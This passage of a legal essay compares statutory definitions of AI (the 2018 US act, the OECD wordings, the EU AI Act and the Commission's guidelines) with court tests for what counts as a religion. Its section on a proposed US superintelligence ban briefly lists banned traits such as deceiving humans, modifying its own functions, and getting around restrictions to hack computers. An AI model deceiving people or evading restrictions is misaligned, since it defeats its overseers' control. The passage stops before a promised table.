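The first definition of AI in a US federal statute was also a comparison with something familiar. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act that Congress passed in 2018 says that "artificial intelligence" includes any of five things:

- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data;
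- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- a system whose designers meant it to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures and neural networks;
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- a system whose designers meant it to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning and deciding.

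The human mind has roughly the same role here as the Quaker's God had in *Seeger*. An official recognises the unfamiliar thing by its likeness to a case everyone accepts. But people can describe the likeness very broadly. Arithmetic is a cognitive task, so a calculator may approximate one, and a thermostat works in varying conditions without much oversight. The definition also specifies some content by naming neural networks and machine learning.

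This breadth did little harm at first, because the section was about organising the Defense Department's own AI research. But later texts borrowed the definition. Custis, Walker and colleagues, who trace the wording of several AI definitions, note that a 2022 statute and a 2025 White House budget office memorandum still refer to the 2018 version. Functional definitions of religion and AI have both moved from a narrow law into other laws that lack the original limits.

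In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition named no technique and made no comparison with human thought, so drafters did not have to say what counts as cognition. But it barely distinguished AI from other software. It could cover a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales, since the forecast serves a human objective and a manager may act on it.

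Congress adopted the OECD's wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 but added three steps. The system must use inputs to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use "model inference" to formulate options. A simple thermostat reads the temperature but builds no model, so these steps probably exclude it. Nathan Walker, who teaches AI law at Rutgers University, complains that the text does not mention generating content, though he thinks one can argue that it covers chatbots.

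The OECD revised its own definition in 2023. The changes look small, but some of them affect what counts:

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Lets in systems with goals that nobody wrote down |
| "make" predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers", from its input, "how to generate" outputs | On a strict reading, leaves out programs that only carry out steps people wrote |
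| Three kinds of output | Adds "content" | Lets in text and image generators without argument |
| "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Makes clear that a possible effect is enough |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Adds varying "adaptiveness after deployment" | Confirms that systems may go on learning after release, but need not |

The EU legislators took "infers" from the revised wording. According to Recital 12 of the AI Act, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. The term is attractive because it avoids both a list like Annex I and an open comparison with people. It also takes some account of the concern that a program may follow rules no person chose.

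Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, criticises the word "infer" in Custis and colleagues' collection. She points out that outside technical writing it suggests reasoning and judgment, so it brings back the comparison with human thought without anyone defending it. She also argues that the word excludes older systems that people call AI, such as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed hand-written rules, and Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov.

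Mitchell also thinks the definition is too broad, because it covers traditional weather forecasting, in which a computer applies equations from physics to sensor readings. The two criticisms are hard to reconcile. If ELIZA does not infer because people wrote its rules, a forecasting program that follows hand-written equations should not infer either. Mitchell could reply that the program draws a conclusion about tomorrow from data about today, but Deep Blue also drew conclusions about the best move from the position on the board. An expert can read "infer" narrowly for one program and broadly for another, which suggests that the definition leaves a lot open to interpretation.

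### A route planner under the OECD wording

A route planner clearly meets the 2019 definition. A driver sets the objective of reaching the station quickly, the program recommends a turn, and the car goes that way.

Under the 2023 wording, whether the planner counts as AI depends on how it works. A basic planner stores a map with a travel time for each road. It starts from the driver's position, repeatedly extends the quickest route it has found so far, and stops when no quicker way to the station is possible. Programmers wrote every step of this procedure, so on a strict reading the program does not infer "how to generate" its output. On a looser reading, it infers the route from the map, and this kind of search has been part of AI research since the field began. The Commission's guidelines add exclusions for simple software, but the OECD's sentence supports either reading.

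A newer planner might learn from millions of past journeys how rain, school holidays and football matches affect traffic. The program itself derives from this data the rule that connects a wet Friday with a delay on a particular bridge, without anyone writing it, so it has the capacity to infer on any reading of the term.

The classification makes no practical difference to most drivers, but the AI Act treats systems for dispatching emergency services as high-risk. If an ambulance service used either planner to choose which crew to send, the Act might cover only one of them, as with the two hiring tools, even though a bad choice by either could delay help for a patient by the same ten minutes.

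The capacity to infer is a functional definition, but it keeps some features of a definition by technique. It describes what a system does internally, and we can learn little from it about the system's role in anyone's life. Clark's test in *Seeger* did not have this problem, because it was about the role of a belief in someone's life.

### The superintelligence bill

The comparison with people appears again in a current American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to reach that level.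 The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The word "match" in the sponsors' summary sets the threshold for "superintelligence" at equality with humans. But as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains, people generally use the term for AI that would surpass even a system equal to human reasoning. Current models already match people at many tasks, so whether they meet the summary's threshold depends largely on how many tasks make a "broad range".

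The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, as quoted in Del Schlangen's opinion piece for Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call reports that others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics would be illegal.

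Schlangen argues that this would outlaw leading models already in use. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. He also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. The bill covers automation without requiring any particular speed, so it could apply even if this doesn't count as "greatly" accelerating research.

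Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems. That may well be true, since a spam filter does not automate AI research, but it does not answer the objection about the leading models. A better answer would be that the sponsors want to cover those models because they consider the models' abilities dangerous. The first trait would then not be over-inclusive, and Schlangen's disagreement would be with the policy. This defence works less well for deception. A poker program that bluffs deceives its human opponents, but they don't need a ban on superintelligence to protect them. If the trait is as broad as Roll Call describes it, the bill needs a limit like the military draft law's requirement that objectors oppose all war.

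"Could lead to" is also harder to apply than *Seeger*'s test. A draft official could compare Seeger with Quakers he had met, but nobody has a superintelligent system to examine. A developer therefore cannot check which traits lead to one, and experts disagree. A developer who guesses wrong could face up to twenty years in prison, and according to Schlangen the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

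In November 2026 Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill could leave out deception and weapons design, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement. The present bill uses that term once and never defines it. When an interviewer asked how the narrower ban would work, Casar referred to the present bill.

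## Tests that weigh several signs of religion

*Yoder* left lower federal courts without a test for separating religion from private philosophy, and many of them began judging disputed groups by how closely they resembled groups that everyone accepts as religions. *Seeger* had already compared beliefs, but only by their importance to the believer. The newer tests compare several features, such as subject matter, scope and ritual, and usually treat none of them as essential.

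### Judge Adams's three signs

In the mid-1970s several New Jersey high schools offered a course in the Science of Creative Intelligence, the theory behind Transcendental Meditation. Students received a personal mantra at a ceremony where the teacher chanted in Sanskrit. Opponents sued, arguing that the schools were establishing a religion. The movement's representatives denied that it was one, because they wanted to keep teaching it in public schools and to keep their federal funding. They lost in a federal appeals court in *Malnak v. Yogi* (1979). Judge Arlin Adams agreed with the result but wrote separately to explain how a court could recognise a religion whose own leaders rejected the name. He proposed three signs:

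- the ideas address fundamental questions, such as life and death or good and evil;
- they are comprehensive, so that they form a system of belief and not an isolated teaching;
- the group has outward signs like those of accepted religions, such as services, clergy, holidays and efforts to win converts.

Adams thought the nature of the ideas mattered most. He also wrote that a religion could exist without any of the outward signs.

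Two years later he applied the same signs to a group that wanted to be recognised as a religion. Frank Africa belonged to MOVE, a Philadelphia organisation that followed the teachings of its founder, John Africa, and rejected modern civilisation as polluted and artificial. He called himself a "Naturalist Minister" and ate only raw food. When Pennsylvania moved him to a state prison that would not supply his diet, he went without food for four days. The superintendent feared that other groups would demand special diets, that stored food would attract rodents, and that prisoners would steal the potatoes and berries to make alcohol.

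Adams (1981), in *Frank Africa, Appellant, v. the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, held that Africa's beliefs were not religious. Nobody disputed Africa's sincerity, which courts treat as a separate question. Adams found that MOVE had no position on the fundamental questions of mortality or the purpose of life, and that Africa's worries about health and pollution were personal and social. He also found that the beliefs were not comprehensive, because they had a single governing idea, a natural life. If that were enough, he wrote, it would be hard to explain why vegetarianism or Social Darwinism was not a religion too. Among outward signs, MOVE lacked special services, a hierarchy and holidays, and Africa had not given the court the founder's written guidelines.

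Adams admitted that his first two findings were open to doubt. Africa's lawyer had argued that MOVE's devotion to nature was a kind of pantheism, the belief that God and the universe are the same. Africa had testified that MOVE members practised their religion whenever they ate, ran or breathed, so their beliefs seemed comprehensive. Adams replied that a person cannot make ideas religious just by saying that they govern his whole life.

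That reply is reasonable, since otherwise every claimant would define religion for himself. The finding on outward signs is weaker. Africa had said that MOVE had no holidays because every day was equally holy, and no ceremonies because every act was religious. Quakers traditionally kept no holy days for much the same reason, and many of their meetings have no ordained clergy. Yet the Supreme Court in *Seeger* had used Quakers as its clear example of religious believers. Adams also counted the missing signs against MOVE, although he had written in *Malnak* that their absence was not decisive.

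One advantage of the method is that its signs do not depend on what a group wants to be called. Adams could therefore call Transcendental Meditation a religion against its leaders' wishes and decide that MOVE was not a religion, though it claimed to be one. An AI regulator would need the same independence, since a company may well prefer that its product not count as AI.

### The Meyers factors

David Meyers, a self-described reverend of the Church of Marijuana, argued that religious freedom protected him from federal drug charges. The appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Utah, Wyoming and four other states, rejected his argument in *United States v. Meyers* (1996) and adopted five factors from the trial judge:

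- ultimate ideas about matters such as life, purpose and death;
- metaphysical beliefs, about a reality beyond the physical world;
- a moral or ethical system;
- comprehensiveness, meaning answers to many or most of the problems that people face;
- the "accoutrements" of religion, which are a founder or prophet, important writings, gathering places, keepers of knowledge, ceremonies, organisation, holidays, diet, clothing and attempts to win converts.

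No single factor is decisive. The trial judge said he would resolve doubts in favour of religion, but Meyers's claim was still far from qualifying. He had testified that his religion was to grow, possess and distribute marijuana, and the church's only ceremony was smoking it and passing it round. The church did have a "bible", a book in praise of hemp. Outward signs like this are easy to acquire, which is a good reason not to let them decide a case.

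### Singularism

Bridger Jensen, a former therapist raised in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, founded Singularism in Provo, Utah, in 2023. Its central teaching is that all people are connected and come from a higher power. Members, called voyagers, drink a tea made from mushrooms containing psilocybin, a hallucinogen that Utah generally prohibits. Over the next five to eight hours, a facilitator writes down the voyager's insights, and Singularism treats these notes as scripture.

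When Jensen opened the centre, he wrote to the mayor and city council to describe the ceremonies and invite officials to visit, but none came. In November 2024, more than a year later, police searched the centre and took the mushrooms and the scripture. Singularism sued under a new Utah statute that bars the government from substantially burdening religious practice unless it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to act on it.

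The county and city replied that Singularism did not meet the *Meyers* criteria (Petrie-Flom Center, *Psychedelics & Drug Policy*, 2025). Federal judge Jill Parrish disagreed on 20 February 2025 (Religion Clause, *Utah RFRA Protects Psilocybin-Using Religious Sect*, 2025) and gave her reasons in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, 2025).

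Parrish began with evidence that is not on the *Meyers* list. Utah's licensing division had investigated Jensen for practising therapy without a licence, and closed the case after he claimed the exemption for clergy. Provo had told Singularism that churches need no business licence for religious activities. Parrish did not consider these decisions binding on the county and city, but she found them persuasive.

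The factors of ultimate ideas and metaphysical beliefs were the easiest to meet. Jensen testified that a spiritual being he calls the OctoGoddess had asked him to help others connect with God. One facilitator described meeting Jesus during a ceremony, and another witness said she had experienced God in the air around her. Parrish found these witnesses very credible and concluded that the ceremonies concerned basic questions about life and a reality beyond the physical world.

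She also found several accoutrements of religion. Every voyager acts as a prophet, the facilitator's notes are scripture, and the ceremony is a careful ritual preceded by a screening interview and sometimes fasting. Singularism also holds ceremonies at the solstices.

The county and city said Singularism had no moral system, and Parrish agreed, because its ethical teaching seemed to be only that people should love one another. This did not matter much under *Meyers*, since a religion may lack any one of the factors.

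The hardest factor was comprehensiveness. Singularism teaches that no organisation, including itself, has all the answers to life's most difficult questions, and it encourages members to work out their own beliefs. The county and city argued that a group with so little doctrine could not be comprehensive. Parrish called this "existential humility", a willingness to revise beliefs about life and death. She thought it wrong to count this against Singularism, partly because such humility helps a society of many faiths to function.

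This is the least convincing part of the order. The factor concerns how many of life's problems a belief system answers, and Singularism's reluctance to answer them is some evidence that it fails. Parrish excused this reluctance on the ground that humility is good for society, which comes close to approving of one religious attitude over another. A dogmatic sect could object that the neutrality rule forbids judges from doing that. She could have conceded the point, as she did on ethics, and still ruled for Singularism, because the other three factors favoured it fairly clearly.

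The officials also pointed to Singularism's fee of about $1,600 for a ceremony in which the mushrooms cost between $50 and $150. Parrish noted that Jensen had earned over $120,000 a year as a therapist and now took $40,800, and she found no sign that profit was his motive. This evidence bears more on his sincerity than on whether the beliefs are religious, but Parrish discusses the two together in her order.

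The district court explained in a footnote that by calling Singularism a religion, it meant only that Singularism was the kind of entity that qualifies for legal protection. It left the question of what religion is to social scientists. A definition that sets the scope of a regulation should make the same limited claim.

### What the Tenth Circuit decided

Utah County had charged Jensen with drug offences in December 2024, five days after Parrish first ruled for him. Her February order let the prosecution continue, but she halted it on 4 August 2025. Utah allows some healthcare systems to use psilocybin in treatment, so she reasoned that its ban was not general and that the state needed a strong justification for applying it to a religious group (Religion Clause, 2025).

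The county and city appealed. Another religious organisation that uses psychedelics supported Singularism and argued that protection should not depend on whether prosecutors consider a religion "legitimate", as Curley (2026) reports in *Religious Org. Backs Psychedelic-Using Church At 10th Circ*.

The Tenth Circuit ruled against Singularism on 5 October 2026, reviving the prosecution of the Utah psilocybin church (Law360, *10th Circ. Revives Prosecution Of Utah Psilocybin Church*). Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit* (2026), a set of case summaries, gives two main grounds. First, federal courts should normally stay out of a state prosecution that is already under way, and Singularism had not shown bad faith, harassment or another reason for an exception. Second, supervised medical use of psilocybin was not comparable to unsupervised religious use, so Utah was not treating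 secular activity better than religion. The judges sent a question about individual exemptions back to the district court.

Justia's summary mentions no ruling on whether Singularism is a religion, and neither ground required one. The appeal was about the August order, so Parrish's use of the *Meyers* factors was probably not under review. But the second ground also involved judging resemblance. Parrish thought a medical programme was similar enough to Singularism's ceremonies to make the ban suspect, and the appeals judges disagreed. Even after deciding that a group is a religion, a court may have to make comparisons that are just as contestable.

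### From fourteen criteria to one

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a longer list to decide which organisations are churches under tax law, a question central to its long dispute with Scientology. Its commissioner, Jerome Kurtz, made the list's fourteen criteria public in 1978. Four concern organisation: a distinct legal existence, a church government, a distinct religious history, and members who belong to no other church. Three concern doctrine: a recognised creed and form of worship, a code of doctrine and discipline, and the church's own literature. Another three concern ministers, who should be ordained, have completed a course of study, and have schools to train them. The last four are established places of worship, regular congregations, regular services and Sunday schools.

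The IRS does not require all fourteen criteria, and it considers other relevant facts. But the first Christians would have satisfied few of the criteria, since they had no seminaries, no Sunday schools and little history.

Courts have tended to concentrate on the congregation. In 1980 a federal judge in Washington wrote that a church must at least include believers who assemble regularly to worship. The Foundation of Human Understanding, which spread its founder Roy Masters's teaching mainly by radio, tested this idea. The Tax Court recognised it as a church in 1987, when it was holding regular services. By the late 1990s it relied on broadcasts, the internet and occasional seminars. The IRS withdrew its church status, and the appeals court for the Federal Circuit agreed in 2010. The judges did not think that people who listened to the same programme at the same time were worshipping together,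 even if they could call in. The Foundation was still a tax-exempt religious charity.

The judges wrote that the Foundation would fail whether they used the fourteen criteria or looked only at whether members worshipped together. Worshipping together has therefore become close to a requirement, and the test now involves little weighing. This makes the outcome easier to predict, since an organisation can find out whether its members meet.

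Singularism might well fail this test. In Filter's *Federal Judge Rules Psilocybin Church Religious-Rights Case Can Proceed*, Jensen said he would not call the group a congregation because it offers "more individual ceremonies". The same group could then be a religion under Utah's statute but not a church for federal tax. These outcomes would be consistent because the two laws have different purposes. Utah's statute protects what a believer does, while the tax rules relieve an institution of paperwork, and a group with no regular congregation has a weaker claim to that relief.

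### Competing tests in one Australian case

In *Church of the New Faith* (1983), Australia's High Court had to decide whether Scientology was a religion, because the state of Victoria exempted religious institutions from payroll tax. The trial judge had thought Scientology's religious side was a sham. All five High Court judges disagreed, but they wrote three opinions, each with a different test.

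Acting Chief Justice Anthony Mason and Justice Gerard Brennan defined religion by its content. They required both belief in a supernatural being, thing or principle and acceptance of rules of conduct that give effect to that belief.

Justices Ronald Wilson and William Deane thought no single feature could serve as the legal criterion, so they listed five signs of a religion: its beliefs involve something supernatural; those beliefs concern humanity's place in the universe and relation to the supernatural; its followers accept standards of conduct or take part in practices with supernatural significance; they form an identifiable group; and they see their beliefs as a religion. A set of ideas that lacked most of these signs would probably not be a religion.

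Justice Lionel Murphy preferred to list conditions that were sufficient, but not necessary, for a body to count as religious. One was that the body claims to be religious and offers a way to find meaning and purpose in life. He saw no reason for officials to be more selective.

Scientology passed all three tests, so the judges did not have to choose between them. They would have had to choose if the claimant had been the South Place Ethical Society, whose members revered truth and beauty but believed in nothing supernatural. The society fails Mason and Brennan's test and easily passes Murphy's. It clearly shows the last two of Wilson and Deane's five signs, but the other three refer wholly or partly to the supernatural, so it would probably fail their test.

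Factor tests can count the same feature more than once. Wilson and Deane's list has five considerations, but a group without supernatural beliefs can fail three of them for that reason alone. The *Meyers* list has a milder form of the same problem, because a group with a rich metaphysics will usually also have ultimate ideas and a comprehensive outlook. A list of signs for AI could easily repeat the mistake. "Learns from data", "adapts after release" and "behaves in ways its makers did not specify" often go together, and a regulator who counted them separately would in effect be counting machine learning three times.

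In the English case *Hodkin*, Toulson based his description of religion on Wilson and Deane's opinion. He kept four of their signs, left out the followers' own view of whether their beliefs are a religion, and did not adopt the idea of weighing the signs.

### Greenawalt's defence of analogy

Kent Greenawalt, a professor at Columbia Law School, gave the fullest defence of this way of reasoning in his 1984 article *Religion as a Concept in Constitutional Law*. He argued that no feature is essential to religion, and that any definition built on a single feature will give results that hardly anyone accepts. Defining religion as "ultimate concern", for example, leaves out the faith of many ordinary churchgoers, who do not put it before everything else, and counts politics or art as a religion for some people who do put those first.

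Greenawalt instead proposed starting with what is indisputably religious and identifying its characteristic features. His list included belief in God, a spiritual realm, a comprehensive view of the world, an afterlife, worship and prayer, a moral outlook tied to these beliefs, practices of repentance and forgiveness, feelings such as awe, sacred texts, and organisation. A court then considers how closely the disputed case resembles the clear ones. A group may count as religious even if it lacks several of these features, and two religious groups may share very few of them.

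Andrew Austin objected that the family resemblance approach does not specify how much resemblance is enough. Greenawalt's answer was that the legal problem should guide the comparison. If a prisoner wants a special diet, a court can look for the features that make it especially harsh to force someone to break a dietary rule, such as a belief that eating the wrong food offends God. Whether the prisoner's group has an organised clergy matters little in that case. In a dispute over a tax exemption for places of worship, organisation and shared worship matter more.

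This seems right, and it would have improved the reasoning in *Africa*, where the lack of holidays had no obvious bearing on whether a man should have to eat cooked food. But judges must still decide which features matter to the purpose and how strongly they must be present. Greenawalt's method gives them better reasons for their answer, though two careful judges could follow it and disagree.

### Familiar faiths and unpredictable results

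A test modelled on existing religions will tend to favour groups that resemble them. For example, a new faith cannot meet the criterion of a distinct religious history, and "Sunday schools", another criterion, are a Christian institution. Adams himself warned of this danger, pointing out that religions now accepted were once unpopular and persecuted. Yet he compared MOVE with the Ten Commandments, the Gospels, the Koran and the Veda, a standard few groups in their first decade would meet.

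Defenders of the method can cite Singularism, which was little more than a year old when Parrish ruled for it. But the evidence she cited included Jesus, prophets, scripture and fasting, all of which would be familiar to a judge in Utah. An equally sincere group with none of these would have been a harder test of whether the method is fair to unfamiliar religions.

This objection is much weaker for AI, because an unfamiliar program has no claim to equal treatment as an unfamiliar faith does. But officials who compare every new product with a chatbot may still miss a dangerous system that doesn't converse. Religious groups that want an exemption also have a reason to adopt outward signs of religion, as the Church of Marijuana did with its bible, while a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to remove signs of AI, for example by no longer calling its product "intelligent". Regulators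 should therefore give very little weight to signs that a company can change without altering what its product does.

The other main objection is that nobody can predict how a court will weigh the factors. *Africa* and the Singularism order are hard to reconcile in places:

| | MOVE (1981) | Singularism (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Health reasons for the practice | The court took them as a sign of a secular outlook | The court held that medical research did not make the practice less religious |
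| Scope of the beliefs | Members said they governed every act, but the court found them too narrow | The group said it lacked all the answers, but the court did not hold this against it |
| Ethical teaching | Its absence counted against the group | Its absence made no difference |

Both results may be correct, since the courts used different lists and Singularism presented evidence of a god, a ceremony and a scripture, while Adams recognised none of these in MOVE. But a lawyer who had read only *Africa* would have given Singularism poor advice on all three points. Adams had defended his signs in *Malnak* as objective guidelines that would prevent "ad hoc justice". They do narrow the argument, since both sides know what to bring evidence about, but they do much less to determine who wins.

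Simple rules can also be unpredictable, as the unexplained exception for Buddhist temples in English law shows. A factor test at least lets a judge openly recognize a religion that lacks one of the usual features, and the judge has to say which other features made up for its absence.

### Conditions for using such a test

Reasoning by resemblance depends on agreement about the clear cases. American judges disagree about whether MOVE's or Thoreau's beliefs are religious, but they agree about Methodists and Muslims. People similarly agree that a neural network that recognises faces is AI and that a program that adds up a payroll is not. But Margaret Mitchell counts Deep Blue as AI although people wrote its rules, and if drafters accepted it as a model case, much other hand-written software would count as AI because it resembles Deep Blue. Drafters would need to settle the model cases first,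 preferably in the law itself.

Published reasons matter because the list of factors gives little guidance without them. Lawyers learn what "comprehensiveness" means by reading why MOVE failed and why Singularism did not. Appeals are also needed to correct outliers, since trial judges will weigh the same signs differently. Both take time. Singularism opened in September 2023, and three years later, with the prosecution revived, Jensen still did not know whether he could lawfully hold a ceremony. In the meantime, the group had lost participants and had been unable to pay its staff for at least a month.

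Article 3(1) of the AI Act requires a system to have every listed feature except the ability to adapt after release, so it is not a factor test. A factor test would work poorly there because firms classify their own products and do not normally publish their reasons. If a firm decides that its hiring tool is not AI, a rejected applicant will rarely know there was a decision to challenge. Reasoned cases could therefore accumulate only slowly, from the few classifications that an authority or a court reviews.

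The Act does use a factor test in a narrower setting, where these conditions are easier to meet. The Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model as posing "systemic risk" after considering criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission alone makes these decisions, and they concern a small number of models. It must publish a list of those models, and a provider can ask it to reassess a designation or can challenge the decision in the EU courts.

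## How the European Commission's guidelines sort software

Most firms will have to apply Article 3(1)'s definition of an AI system to their own products, so the AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines explaining it. The Commission divides the definition into seven elements and describes four kinds of software that it considers outside the definition. It warns against applying the definition mechanically and says it cannot give an exhaustive list of the systems that are covered or excluded. It advises firms to look at each system's architecture and functions.

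This advice makes the guidelines resemble the factor tests for religion, although the Act requires every element except one. The resemblance is closest in the treatment of inference, where the Commission considers several factors, such as how long people have used a method and how well it performs, without saying how much each one counts.

### The seven elements

| Element | The Commission's reading | What it keeps out |
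|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Required; covers quantum computers and even biological systems that compute | No software |
| Autonomy | Required; the system acts with some independence from people | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | Optional; the system may go on learning in use | Nothing |
| Objectives | Required, but may be implicit in the training data or the system's behaviour | Almost nothing |
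| Inference | Required; a "key, indispensable condition" | Most ordinary software |
| Outputs | Required; predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Programs that only display or summarise data |
| Influence on an environment | Required; the environment may be physical or virtual | Very little |

The Commission distinguishes between the phase when a system is built and the phase when it is used, and a system does not need to have all these features in both. A program that learns from data once and then stays fixed may do nothing but arithmetic in use, but it can still qualify because of how its makers built it.

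The threshold for autonomy is low. A program meets it if it produces a recommendation that nobody specified exactly, even when a clerk types in the figures. The Commission also says that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because the capacity to infer is what makes a system autonomous. If so, autonomy (the second element) adds little to inference (the fifth), and a firm that treated them as separate evidence would be counting one feature twice.

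The guidelines sort software mainly by whether it infers. Inference can mean obtaining outputs from inputs when a system is in use, which nearly every program does, or deriving a model or algorithm when the system is being built. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, and uses recital 12 to identify the techniques that make such inference possible, which are machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

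Although Article 3(1) names no technique, firms that follow the guidelines will still have to check which technique they used. The Commission has also brought back part of the deleted Annex I by listing "search and optimisation methods" in paragraph 39 of the guidelines as logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

### Four kinds of software outside the definition

The Commission excludes:

- aids to mathematical optimisation, which speed up or approximate an established calculation, such as a weather model that uses machine learning to estimate what clouds will do;
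- basic data processing, which follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, such as a database search for last month's customers;
- classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly, such as the methods in a traditional chess program;
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.

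Basic data processing is the easiest of these to justify, because the Commission's examples closely follow recital 12's exclusion of systems based on rules written by people. A sales dashboard, for example, shows totals and trends but does not recommend which products to promote.

The exclusion for optimisation goes further. One example is a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate power and bandwidth. That system learns from data, makes a prediction and affects a physical network, so it seems to have every element of Article 3(1). The Commission excludes it because the learning only makes an established task more efficient. This may be sensible, since a badly allocated satellite channel threatens few people's rights, but the reason concerns the system's purpose rather than whether it infers.

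The Commission's general explanation for excluding some systems is that they infer only "in a narrow manner" and have a "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, point out that nobody has defined "limited capacity". The words "adjust autonomously their output" are also hard to reconcile with the seven elements. If they mean that a system continues to learn in use, the Commission is excluding software partly because it lacks a feature that the Commission calls optional. If they mean only that the output varies with the input, almost every program does this.

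### Search programs and expert systems

Paragraph 39 lists search and optimisation among AI techniques, but paragraph 42 excludes some optimisation and paragraph 48 excludes some search. The example in paragraph 48 is a chess program that uses the minimax method. Such a program looks ahead through sequences of moves and replies, scores the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote, and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply. The Commission excludes the program because it can assess positions "without requiring prior learning from data".

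That reason would also exclude expert systems that work only from what specialists wrote down, without learning from data. Yet the Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI. In paragraph 55 it then mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the others.

The formula that a chess program uses to score a position contains expert knowledge, for example about how much a rook is worth or how dangerous an exposed king is. So the difference may not be that a diagnostic system reasons from knowledge about the world while a chess program only follows a procedure. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), from the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, finds no obvious logic behind the examples and traces the problem to recital 12, which was already contradictory about human-written rules.

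A basic route planner, which searches a map by following steps that programmers wrote, is hard to classify under the guidelines. Its maker could cite paragraph 39 to argue that it is AI because it searches, or paragraph 46 to argue that it is basic data processing because it follows predefined instructions.

### A lender's logistic regression

Suppose a lender wants to estimate how likely each applicant is to default. It multiplies each fact about the applicant, such as income, existing debt or past late payments, by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a number *z*. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts *z* into a probability between 0 and 1. People choose the facts and the form of the equation, but a computer finds the weights that best fit the records of past borrowers. The rule therefore comes partly from people and partly from data, and Article 3(1) sets no minimum for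 how much must come from data.

The reading that excludes this model relies on paragraph 42, where the Commission says the definition does not cover systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It adds that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Bertuzzi's *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025) reported at the time that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper for some 2,500 banks and insurers, calls the exclusion explicit.

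Industry also has an argument that does not depend on paragraph 42. In *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026), the German Association of Actuaries tested generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, against each of the seven elements. It concluded that these models lack autonomy, adaptiveness and inference, because experts specify the equation, the weights stay fixed between updates, and anyone can see how each input affects the result.

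Two of these three findings do not show that a model falls outside the definition. Adaptiveness is optional, so a model without it can still qualify. The actuaries' standard for autonomy is much stricter than the Commission's, which a program meets by turning a clerk's figures into a recommendation. On inference, the actuaries mostly describe the finished model, while the Commission looks at how people built it.

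The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), argued that the Act covers logistic regression. On its reading, paragraph 42 excludes systems that *improve* optimisation, and mentions regression only as an example of a method such systems might improve. The exclusion would then apply to a program that makes a regression run faster, but not to a bank's use of regression to decide who gets a loan. ICCL also cites recital 12, which says that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission claims that a model can have this capacity and still count as basic data processing, which contradicts the recital.

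ICCL's argument from paragraph 45 is weaker. The paragraph contrasts automatic adjustments that make a system run better with adjustments to its "decision making models". ICCL places decisions about people, such as who is eligible for public assistance, in the second category. But the paragraph is about systems that adjust themselves, and an ordinary credit model does not change until somebody refits it.

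In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven find paragraph 42 confusing for another reason. Fitting a regression is an optimisation problem, since the computer looks for the weights with the smallest error, but so is fitting any other machine-learning model. They also note that the governments' compromise draft of the Act named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique.

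ICCL's conclusion seems the better reading of the Act. The Commission defines basic data processing as involving no modelling at any stage, and fitting weights to data on past borrowers is modelling in any ordinary sense. The banks' account of what the Commission meant in paragraph 42 is at least as plausible as ICCL's, because the Commission names logistic regression there and then says that "those models" do too little. But the Court of Justice has to interpret the Act, and what the Commission meant does not bind it.

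### Two scorecards with nearly the same results

Poretschkin and Naeven also propose five levels of inference, according to how much of a model comes from data. The last two columns of this table show what happens at each level under the two readings of paragraph 42.

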